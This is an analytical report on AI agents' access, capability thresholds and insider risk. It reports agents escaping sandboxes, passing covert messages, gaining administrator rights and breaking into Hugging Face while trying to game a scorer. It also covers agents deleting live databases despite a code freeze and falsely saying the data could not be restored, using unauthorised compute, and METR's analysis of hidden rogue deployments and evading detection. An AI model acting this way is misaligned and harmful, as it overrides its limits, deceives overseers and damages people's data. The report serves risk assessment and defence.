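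This rule may well be right to treat a strong model behind an ordinary account or a container as an administrator, unless the company has tested its own set-up. Critics could object that the rule would cover almost every office agent and make companies pay for safeguards they do not need, but the second condition can save a good deal of that expense when the model is weaker. In Marchand and colleagues' tests, for instance, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in only 18% of runs, even though every container had a weakness. That rate is still too high for the model to count as restricted there, but the same model might fail consistently against a well-maintained container.

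The assistant in the earlier example can delete a company's live customer database and daily backups but not the weekly copy held by another firm. If a password for the weekly copy is stored on one of the company's servers, and the assistant could become administrator of that server, the assessor should assume the assistant can delete the weekly copy too. If only the other firm can delete the copy, and it checks each request by phoning a named person, controlling the company's whole network would not be enough. The assistant would also have to deceive the person who answers the phone or break into the other firm, and the threshold should reflect the capability needed for that.

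## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents had limited but authorised access at OpenAI and none at Hugging Face. The incident is therefore a rare real-world case in which the same group of models acted as both insiders and outsiders within a few weeks.

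OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the fullest account. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day, and one of the three investigators was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before either company knew whose agents were responsible.

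Most of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. It could install software from an internal package service, which many agents accessed with the same low-level credential. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI. Agents stuck on such tasks often looked for ways to cheat.

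### What happened, and who noticed

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to reach the internet through the package service during training, failed, and began leaving messages for one another on it | Nothing reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
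| 26–27 June | Became administrators of the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service and withdrew the shared credential; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–9 July | Reached the internet again, and took control of the virtual machines around two sandboxes | Nothing reported |
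| 10–13 July | Found Hugging Face users' credentials and broke into the company's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Became administrators of the package service again, and of an OpenAI cluster | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders began stopping the tests |
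| 20 July | – | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents |

According to the software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of a break-in on its own systems.

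*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. The company accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. On 27 June its monitoring worked and staff investigated, but the test continued on advice that OpenAI doesn't explain. However, a real break-in that comes from a hacking test is easy to mistake for normal activity.

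On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud and created a new administrator account. One agent finished its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. METR's investigation did not cover that claim, and the response on 27 June shows that an alert may not be enough.

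### Raising access inside OpenAI

The agents needed little technical skill to start working together. Their shared credential let them upload to the package service as well as download software from it, so they could leave each other messages without breaking into anything. OpenAI had not intended this use, but the credential allowed it, as had happened at PocketOS.

Becoming administrators was much harder. On 26 June, agents exploited a previously unknown weakness to gain administrator rights with the shared credential. They then created their own accounts, which gave them continuing control of the service.

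On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the weakness and stopped giving the shared credential to new research workloads. This allows a rough comparison of the same service with and without that credential. The agents' next attempts to become administrators failed. They succeeded on 13 July, about five and a half days after the new test runs began, by exploiting another unknown weakness.

Reducing the agents' access may have slowed them down, but it's unclear from the comparison by how much. OpenAI removed the credential and closed the weakness at the same time, and many agents spent much of the following week on other projects, including the attack on Hugging Face.

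The third time, on 19 July, was easier because agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in a part of the service that anyone could read without logging in. They used it to make themselves administrators again, then became administrators of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud (a group of computers that engineers manage as one system).

The agents on 13 July needed an unknown weakness to gain control of the package service, while those on 19 July only had to find what earlier agents had left behind and understand how to use it. This is the incident's clearest example of access reducing the skill an agent needs, and it also shows that an agent can inherit access from earlier ones. The leftover material made only part of the task easier, because taking over the cluster still required further work.

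### From a user's credential to Hugging Face's clusters

The agents' first credentials for Hugging Face belonged to ordinary users and were already exposed on the internet. An agent had already found such a credential on 13 May, during a training task with permitted internet access, and used it to search for a file.

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found more credentials. OpenAI counts 14 that worked and METR counts two. The difference hardly matters here, because one was enough to use the platform as a customer. None of them gave the agents control over Hugging Face's own systems.

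The agents then advanced in three stages, according to OpenAI:

- About 19 hours after finding the credentials, they got a production server to reveal confidential information, including some of the company's own credentials.
- About 11 hours later, they ran their own commands on a production worker, one of the programs that process data on Hugging Face's live service.
- In under 13 more hours, they went from that one worker to administrative access and control of underlying machines across several clusters.

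The agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. The level of control described as "administrative access" varied by cluster. On one cluster, they could view what an administrator could, though OpenAI describes this access as read-only. On others, they could start their own programs with high privileges.

The agents took less than half as long to get from the first worker to several clusters as they had taken to reach that worker. One reason is that the compromised systems held further credentials, so breaking into one system could provide access to others. But the number of attackers also rose quickly, so the shorter time doesn't prove that the later stage was easier. METR estimates that on 11 July, the share of active agents on the message board taking part in the attack grew from about 20% to more than 90%.

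*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions the attackers took between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. Willison (2026) reports the company's view that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, and that the main difference was speed. If so, the agents had an advantage partly because they could test many routes at once and quickly replace those that failed.

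The agents did much less damage than their access might have allowed. They reached internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its platform. METR describes an agent that obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete some of Hugging Face's running machines. The agent chose not to do so on ethical grounds, although it kept using other stolen credentials. It had the access and probably the skill to cause that harm, and only its propensity, in this case its decision not to act, prevented it.

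### How far the accounts agree

Hugging Face estimates that the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI's timestamps are consistent with this, showing about 2.4 days between the first leak of internal information and the last action Hugging Face recovered. METR's sequence of the main events also matches OpenAI's. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

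The accounts differ more on motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their test tasks. METR concluded that most were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or records of other agents' work, though METR did not check these classifications carefully. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, and they might have taken a different route if they had set out to destroy Hugging Face's data.

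METR's independence had limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

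The investigation also excluded most of what happened inside OpenAI. METR saw one transcript from 26 June, from the agent believed to have been the first to become an administrator, but did not examine the events of 19 July. OpenAI, Hugging Face and an outside reviewer all support the account of the Hugging Face break-in. The account of the agents' actions inside OpenAI depends mostly on OpenAI, although it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings.

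### What the two models achieved

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran an internal OpenAI research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The internal model was about the same size as Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be especially persistent and to work with other agents.

| Stage at Hugging Face | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
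|---|---|---|
| Use an exposed user credential | Yes | Yes |
| Run code on a production worker | Yes | Yes, by repeating a method that another agent had used |
| Read private data | Yes | Yes, in small amounts |
| Control an underlying production machine | Yes | None reported |
| Gain administrative access to a cluster | Yes | None reported |

The Sol agent that ran code on a production worker also obtained temporary credentials for the underlying machine. These let it read some information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider access. Another Sol agent read private data with a credential it had obtained from other agents.

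A publicly released model of mid-2026, with its usual safeguards reduced, could therefore run code on a company's production system after another agent had found a way in. Finding the way in and then taking control of whole clusters may have required more capability or persistence.

The internal model could also have looked more capable than Sol partly because more agents were running it. METR's main set of transcripts came from 1,074 agents running the internal model and 122 running Sol. If every agent had the same one-in-1,000 chance of finding a particular step, the chance that at least one agent found it would be about 66% for the internal model and about 11% for Sol.

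Sol failed on AISI's Zero Energy range, which suggests that it was weaker than the GPT-6 models. But AISI did not test the internal research model there, so Sol's result can't show how much of the difference at Hugging Face came from skill.

Persistence also makes the comparison harder, because a model that keeps trying for days may reach a system that an equally skilled model fails to reach only because it stopped sooner. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack when their tasks were harder or they did more reasoning.

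### Why the inside and outside results are hard to compare

Agents took control of a package service and later a cluster at OpenAI. They also attacked Hugging Face's production systems, which had different weaknesses and defences. If one attack took longer than the other, the reason could be the target rather than the agents' position.

The two attacks were also connected, because the agents' access inside OpenAI helped them attack Hugging Face. They had to get past OpenAI's network controls first, and they used OpenAI's package service to share credentials and methods.

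The agents also had advantages in the outside attack. They found working credentials that somebody else had exposed, so their success does not show that they could have obtained those credentials from a careful user. Hugging Face also lets customers submit data for its servers to process, so outsiders can interact with its production systems in a way that many other companies would not allow.

Because the agents shared with one another, it is difficult to say what any single agent could do. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A capability threshold based on a test of one agent could therefore be too high for a company that runs hundreds of agents that can communicate. Nobody has published the number of failed attempts at each stage, so a success rate can't be calculated from the incident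 for either position.

Before July, OpenAI had trained the internal model during the weeks when agents could use the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet. When OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, it erased the old messages and withdrew the shared credential, but it did not retrain the model. Like the former employees in the human insider cases, the agents may have kept useful knowledge after losing some of their access.

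OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. In its preliminary experiments after the incident, its normal product set-up made agents less likely to attack systems outside their task, by a factor of up to 100 or more. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often released models would behave this way, but the reduced safeguards matter less for judging what the models could do.

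The attack may not show the limit of the agents' ability. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs.

A fair comparison would test the same model on the same network with the same goal, starting either with an employee's account or with no access. Testers would have to keep the time, computing budget, number of agents and opportunities to share findings the same in both cases, and run each case often enough to estimate its success rate.

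## The access agents are given and the harm they have done with it

The agents in the July incident had to find unknown weaknesses before they controlled anything important. In many ordinary companies, agents can change data from the start. In a survey by Amplify Partners (2026), 89% of teams that use agents said their agents could write data, up from 52% a year earlier. Amplify, an investment firm, published the survey with Notion and Vercel, which sell AI products, and all three benefit if agents look widely used. "Write data" could also mean anything from adding a calendar entry to overwriting a customer database, so working out what an agent could damage takes a much more detailed list of what it can change.

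### Listing an agent's access

The easiest access to list is what the agent holds in its own name. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys. They also want companies to keep a register of agents, refuse access to any agent or key missing from it, and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. If a company does all this, an assessor can start from the register.

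Many agents use a person's login instead. NIST said in August 2026 that it had quickly become common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials. An agent with an employee's login can do anything the employee is allowed to do, including things the employee never does and may not know about. The assessor therefore has to list all the employee's permissions, even if the agent's task needs only a few of them.

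People can also use an agent's access to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. The six agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's computers. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and delete some security logs. The agent does both, using its own permissions to delete logs the employee had no right to delete. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy". To catch this problem, the assessor has to record both what the agent can reach and who can give it instructions.

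Credentials that the agent could find are harder to list. According to Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, keys turn up in configuration files, notes and logs, and an agent with narrow permissions may still find one that somebody left there. Captain Compliance sells privacy software and may have an interest in stressing this risk, but the problem did occur at PocketOS. The assessor should search every place the agent can read for keys, then check with the issuing service what each one allows.

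The last entry is what the agent may do without anyone's approval. This often depends on a setting that a single user can change.

The table shows how far the official list can be from the real one, using an invented coding agent at a small company.

| Type of access | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Its own credentials | A token for the test system | The same token |
| Borrowed from a user | None | A developer's account, with everything the developer can open |
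| Credentials it could find | None | A key in an old settings file that can delete the live database |
| Actions without approval | Reading files and running tests | Everything, because the developer switched off the approval prompts |

This agent would need only to read a file and make one call to a cloud provider to harm a customer, although on paper it would first have to break out of the test system.

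### Why the official list goes wrong

Companies often give agents broad access because narrow access causes delays. The six agencies illustrate this with an imaginary purchasing agent that can use a company's financial systems, email and contracts. The company checks these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on it, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool it uses can then change contracts and approve payments, even though no single person decided to give the tool that much power.

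An agent may also keep access after the company has withdrawn it, because some systems check permissions only when the agent starts up. Captain Compliance notes that companies give long-lasting keys to agents that run only briefly. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job ends.

Sometimes the owner doesn't know what a credential allows. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company had not realised its token would permit that kind of access. If an assessor had asked PocketOS what the token allowed, the company would have given a wrong answer even if it answered honestly.

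### What people let agents do

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked what permissions they gave agents, how they reviewed the agents' work, and whether an AI had ever taken a harmful action and tried to hide it. The published analysis covers productivity and does not yet report the answers to those questions.

Meyers, who runs the law firm Akerman, reports second-hand in *A CEO Perspective on METR’s Frontier AI Risk Findings* that roughly 40% of respondents to a METR survey let agents run commands without restriction for low-stakes work. Meyers describes the respondents as people who work with frontier agents. They may be the same 349 people, who are a poor sample of office workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, many respondents were instead recruited through its staff's networks, and half regularly used Anthropic's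 coding agent, Claude Code.

An agent that can run any command can use whatever its computer can reach, however trivial its task, so giving it only low-stakes work is less reassuring than it sounds. PocketOS's agent was working on a low-stakes staging task when it found a token that could be used to do serious harm.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has much more data, though only on Anthropic's own models. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

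Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. That may work well when a long coding task slowly goes off course, but it would have been little use at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

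Approval prompts let users block dangerous actions, but users approve almost every request. Anthropic had found that users approved about 93% of requests, and *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) later cited Anthropic data that put the figure at 97% for individual commands. These rates do not prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, almost the same rate as someone who always clicked "yes". A user who rejected 3% could still approve the dangerous one. To judge whether prompts work, Anthropic would need to measure how many dangerous requests users refuse.

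Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers built. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 0.8% looked irreversible.

Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not tell whether some actions were only simulated or whether customers had other safeguards. The figures also count actions rather than tasks. If irreversible actions were spread randomly, about 55% of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so the real share is likely lower, but it could still be well above 0.8%.

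Most irreversible actions are harmless, such as Anthropic's example of sending an email to a customer. But people were less involved in harder tasks. They had some role in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

In a survey published with Amplify, Notion reports that 73% of teams using agents contain them with human approval and 60% with access controls. It is unfortunate that fewer teams use access controls, because they still work when the person supervising the agent is tired or in a hurry.

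### Government guidance in 2026

In guidance published in May 2026, the six agencies wrote that "Privileges assigned to agents directly determine the level of risk they can introduce." The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Several recommendations apply directly to destructive actions:

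- A human should approve actions that would be costly to get wrong, such as deleting critical records or resetting a system.
- The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should have no say in it.
- Agents should not be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs that record what they do.
- Organisations should be able to reverse an agent's actions.

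Much current use goes further than the agencies advise. Anthropic's data include agents that install fixes on live web applications and others that retrieve patients' medical records. The agencies would presumably not call either job low-risk, though some of this activity may be simulated.

The guidance is expert advice. Its scenarios are hypothetical, and the agencies do not measure how much each precaution reduces harm. They admit that current methods for evaluating agents can miss critical security problems. But the recommendation to limit permissions doesn't depend on those methods, because an agent can't use a permission it doesn't have and can't obtain.

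NIST is working on the narrower problem of how to identify agents and authorise what they do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session where next steps were still under discussion. In its August post, NIST called credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". It wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

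### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web application with an AI agent from Replit, which provides coding tools and hosting. According to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days and also kept the application's database on Replit. The database held business executives' contact details.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody should change anything. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. The agent deleted the live database anyway. It then told him he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself.

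The freeze was only an instruction and did not remove the agent's permission to change the live database. The agent was working in development, where it should not have needed that permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also improved its system for undoing changes and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

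According to documentation quoted in The Stack, restoring an earlier version on Replit also undoes later edits and database changes. A customer who noticed the deletion a week late could therefore lose a week's work to get the old data back.

Vanlightly, a software engineer, describes another case from the same month, a few days after Lemkin's, in which Google's Gemini coding agent deleted the files of a user who was just trying it out.

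### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS's agent was assigned only a staging task, but it searched unrelated files and found a token that let it delete live data, according to Botcrawl's summary of founder Jer Crane's account. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane also accuses the industry of marketing AI safety faster than it delivers it.

The Verge points out that parts of the story come from the agent's own explanation, which may be unreliable. An AI model asked why it did something can give a convincing but wrong answer. The deletion and the token's broad permissions are better established than the agent's reasons for using the token.

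Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the company lost months of customer data. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database or its backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway later recovered the data and widened its policy of waiting 48 hours before permanently deleting data. The policy presumably had not covered the agent's call.

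Any one of several ordinary safeguards could have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse: a token limited to its purpose, a confirmation step, a backup stored elsewhere, or the 48-hour delay.

### Meta, March 2026

An engineer at Meta asked an internal AI agent a routine question and followed its advice, which was wrong. Knowles (2026) reports in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that the change made a large amount of company and user data visible to employees who should not have had access. Meta confirmed the incident, which lasted about two hours and set off a "Sev-1" alert, a label companies use for serious problems.

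AI Incident Database's *Meta internal AI agent* says more cautiously that the agent "reportedly" gave the advice and that this "allegedly" led to the exposure. In both accounts, the engineer made the change. The agent didn't need permission to alter anyone's access, because the engineer had that permission and trusted the agent's advice.

A list of the agent's credentials would not have shown this risk. The obvious safeguard is to have someone who has not relied on the agent's answer do a second check before any change that gives more people access to sensitive data.

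### When ordinary competence is enough

None of these agents used any attack skill. Deleting a database, calling a cloud provider and explaining access settings are normal engineering tasks, and companies use agents because agents can do such tasks. Similarly, the bank employees altered records with ordinary commands.

The argument can be stated more exactly. Let $J$ be the capability an agent needs to do its job acceptably, and let $H$ be the capability it needs to cause a particular harm from its position. If the harmful action is no harder than the work the agent already does, then

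$$H \le J$$

and any agent good enough for the job is also able to cause the harm. A capability test cannot clear such an agent. A model weak enough to pass would be too weak to be useful.

This holds only if the agent already has permission for the harmful action, nobody else has to approve it, and doing it once or simply repeating it is enough to cause the harm. If the agent also has to hide what it has done, defeat a reviewer or destroy a copy held by another company, $H$ may be far above $J$.

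The accidents are good evidence for $H \le J$ when the harm is the loss of live data. They do not show the lowest capability that would be enough to cause this harm, because nobody repeated them with weaker models. But a model that could not make a single call to a cloud provider would be of little use for managing cloud systems.

Meta's case is less clear, because bad advice does harm only if somebody believes it. The agent had to be competent enough for the engineer to trust its wrong answer. A much weaker model might have given an answer so poor that the engineer ignored it.

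Greater capability can make accidents less likely while making deliberate harm easier. A more capable agent at PocketOS might have noticed that the token gave access to live data, and stopped. A company that adds safeguards only when it adopts a stronger model could therefore leave a weaker, more error-prone one with the same dangerous token.

We can't tell from these cases how often agents cause harm with the access they have. The AI Incident Database collects reports of things that went wrong, and nobody reports the many days when an agent had permission to delete a database and didn't. We would need that rate to estimate expected harm, though not to set a capability threshold.

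### Were these just small accidents at badly run companies?

A critic could fairly say that none of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Lemkin and PocketOS got their data back, and Meta's exposure ended within hours. No one died, and the losses were far below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. A careful administrator would have prevented all three incidents, and human engineers also delete databases by mistake.

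Much of this is right, but the losses were limited partly by circumstances that the agents did not control and the victims could not count on.

| Accident | What limited the loss | What would have made it serious |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The data was recoverable, and Lemkin did not accept the agent's word that it wasn't | Lemkin gives up, or the database holds something people need that day, such as prescriptions |
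| PocketOS | Railway managed to restore the data | No copy survives, or the agent has the same rights over thousands of companies' data |
| Meta | The data was visible to employees for about two hours | The data becomes public, or nobody notices for months |

Some of these changes require no extra skill from the agent. An agent that works for a cloud provider might be able to delete any customer's storage. It could then delete 12,000 customers' data by repeating the task of deleting one customer's. If each customer lost $83,000, the median in Verizon's insurance figures, the total would be about $1 billion. The provider might stop the agent long before then, but only if it limited how much one agent may delete or had somebody who would notice quickly.

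The same applies to harm to people. An agent that deletes a hospital's medication records by mistake needs no more skill than one that deletes a list of business contacts. The harm depends on whether the hospital can work safely until it restores the records. Uses in which a mistake could hurt people still seem uncommon in Anthropic's data, where software engineering accounts for nearly half of all agent actions and no other field for more than a few per cent. But the data also contain a small group of agents that respond to fire emergencies and another that moves reactive chemicals in laboratories, though Anthropic cannot confirm that these were real.

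Subtly corrupting data can be worse than deleting it, but would require more capability. Deleted data is obvious, so people start restoring it straight away. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and somebody notices corruption after 40, every backup may contain the corrupted records. To do this on purpose, an agent would have to choose changes that look normal and keep them from being noticed for more than a month. An agent could also corrupt records by accident, but the damage would stay hidden that long only by luck.

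The complaint about poor administration is partly right, because better administration would have prevented these accidents and costs far less than restricting a model everywhere. But an agent operates with whatever old keys and careless settings the company using it has. The surveys suggest that broad permissions are common, at least among heavy users. Human insiders benefited from similar neglect, such as shared passwords that nobody changed after an employee left. An assessor should judge the company as it is, and again after it has fixed the problem.

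The fixes change what an agent would have to be able to do to cause harm. After Replit separated its databases, an agent working in the development environment would have to obtain access to live data before it could delete any. With a 48-hour delay on deletion, an agent at a company like PocketOS would have to keep everyone from noticing for two days or find a way to remove the delay. None of these is part of an ordinary coding job, so testing the model's capability would again give the company useful information.

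## Agents working inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models as agents to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next models. Like the agents at Replit and PocketOS, these agents often have an engineer's tools and permissions. At an AI company, those permissions may cover the code that trains new models, the tests that check them for dangerous behaviour, and large computing clusters. They may even cover the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

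Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies should assess internal deployment separately, partly because of the agents' access and partly because outsiders know little about it. A company usually runs its most capable models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 for about six months before its public launch. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also work with versions that lack the usual safety filters.

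Some models may never be released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily use an unreleased model, "Model 2", to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering. Anthropic considers it more capable than Mythos 5. A company that checked models against its capability thresholds only before a public release would never check a model it didn't release.

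### What METR examined

The broadest public assessment of agents working inside AI companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR assessed whether the companies' own agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission".

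Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast research was moving. For almost three weeks of the assessment window, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview, which the public had not yet heard of. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) points out that METR does not say whether it tested that model.

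METR assessed each company as a whole, and designed the exercise so that it could repeat it at intervals instead of waiting for a release. That suits a risk that depends on agents' permissions as well as on the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evidence, which falls under three headings:

- **Means** covers the harmful actions agents could take. METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents.
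- **Motive** covers whether agents might attempt such actions. METR looked at real incidents, cheating in its own tests and the incentives that training creates. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.
- **Opportunity** covers whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. As part of this work, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model.

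These headings correspond roughly to capability, propensity and opportunity. The evidence on opportunity is probably strongest for Anthropic, because only Anthropic hosted a researcher in this way.

On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once it was hard enough. In another task, METR told Opus 4.6 to use a particular OpenAI model, but the account had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 instead used a free model that it found someone offering online.

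That case suggests that an agent might start a rogue deployment without any long-term plan, because extra computing power would help it finish its task. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain lasting power.

### Starting a rogue deployment

An agent working for an employee can usually use that employee's normal tools, including those that start jobs on the company's cloud computers. 80,000 Hours reports that many people in technology companies also let agents inherit all their permissions and act without asking, although AI companies may be more careful than most.

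With that access, the models could obtain roughly as much computing power as their user could, set up machines to run agents, and hide this from a user who was not looking closely. They might be able to deploy about one copy of a frontier model this way. METR also found gaps in monitoring during the exercise, which Anthropic has been closing.

An agent that runs experiments already starts cloud jobs as part of its work. Starting one that nobody asked for takes little extra skill, so beginning a small rogue deployment requires about the same capability as the job itself. As with the coding agents that deleted databases, a capability test cannot rule out this harm for a model that is good enough to do the work.

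Copying the weights is harder, at least at some companies. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the weights, so an agent with one employee's permissions would still have to persuade someone else. In May 2026 it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had introduced a similar rule it was planning, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta. An agent with the same job might therefore need much less capability to steal a model from one company than from another.

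METR concluded that agents in early 2026 "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It based this judgement on many kinds of evidence and gave no probability. The claim about means is the most convincing, because starting such a deployment requires little beyond what agents do every day.

### Keeping it running

METR also concluded that the agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

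Part of the difficulty is time. An agent needs to start a deployment only once, but it has to avoid discovery every day afterwards. If the chance of discovery on any day is $d$, the chance of lasting $n$ days is

$$P_{\text{lasting}} = (1-d)^n$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that a hidden copy of a model has a 2% chance of being discovered each day. It then has about a 55% chance of staying hidden for 30 days. If discovering one copy exposes the rest, ten copies have about a 0.2% chance of staying hidden that long. To raise that chance back to 55%, the agents would have to cut each copy's daily risk from 2% to about 0.2%. In practice, the daily risk would rise once people suspected something and looked harder, making it even more difficult to stay hidden.

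The same position therefore has several capability thresholds for what looks like a single harm.

| What the agent achieves | What it needs beyond its ordinary work | METR's judgement for early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a small rogue deployment | Little, if it has an employee's permissions | Plausible |
| Hides a large one from an active investigation | Stealth over a long period, and a good idea of what investigators will check | Beyond the agents |
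| Keeps one going through a determined shutdown | A way to anticipate the company's response and recover from it | Beyond the agents |

METR found agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent will do than at tasks where they can easily check their progress. On MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, agents can recreate complex programs that would take a person weeks, without seeing the source code. They can test their version of a program and fix any mistakes they find, but an agent hiding from its employer may not get a second try after a mistake.

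AISI's cyber ranges are undefended and allow repeated attempts, so a model can do very well on one and still lack the capabilities it would need to withstand an investigation.

Rein tested judgement more directly. According to 80,000 Hours, he collected 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's oversight and 16 that would not, and the company's best internal models were barely better than chance at telling them apart. The test could have missed a modest ability, because with only 32 strategies, a model would have to sort about 22 correctly before luck became an unlikely explanation. But an agent planning a rogue deployment would have to come up with a good strategy itself, which is probably harder than recognising one.

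Other evidence supports this less directly. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing. The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco, where it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them for sale. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. Neither case involved hiding from anyone, so they are better evidence about judgement than about stealth.

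Rein thought that Anthropic would catch a deeply misaligned Claude within a few days, or weeks at most. By then the model might have taken some early steps towards sabotage, but staff could find and reverse most of them.

### Which threshold applies

An assessor has to decide whether a harm is complete once the agent acts or requires the agent to keep acting. Running thousands of agents on stolen computing power for months requires more capability because the agent has to avoid detection throughout. Deleting every copy of a safety team's results requires less, since the results would still be lost if the company found the agent the next day.

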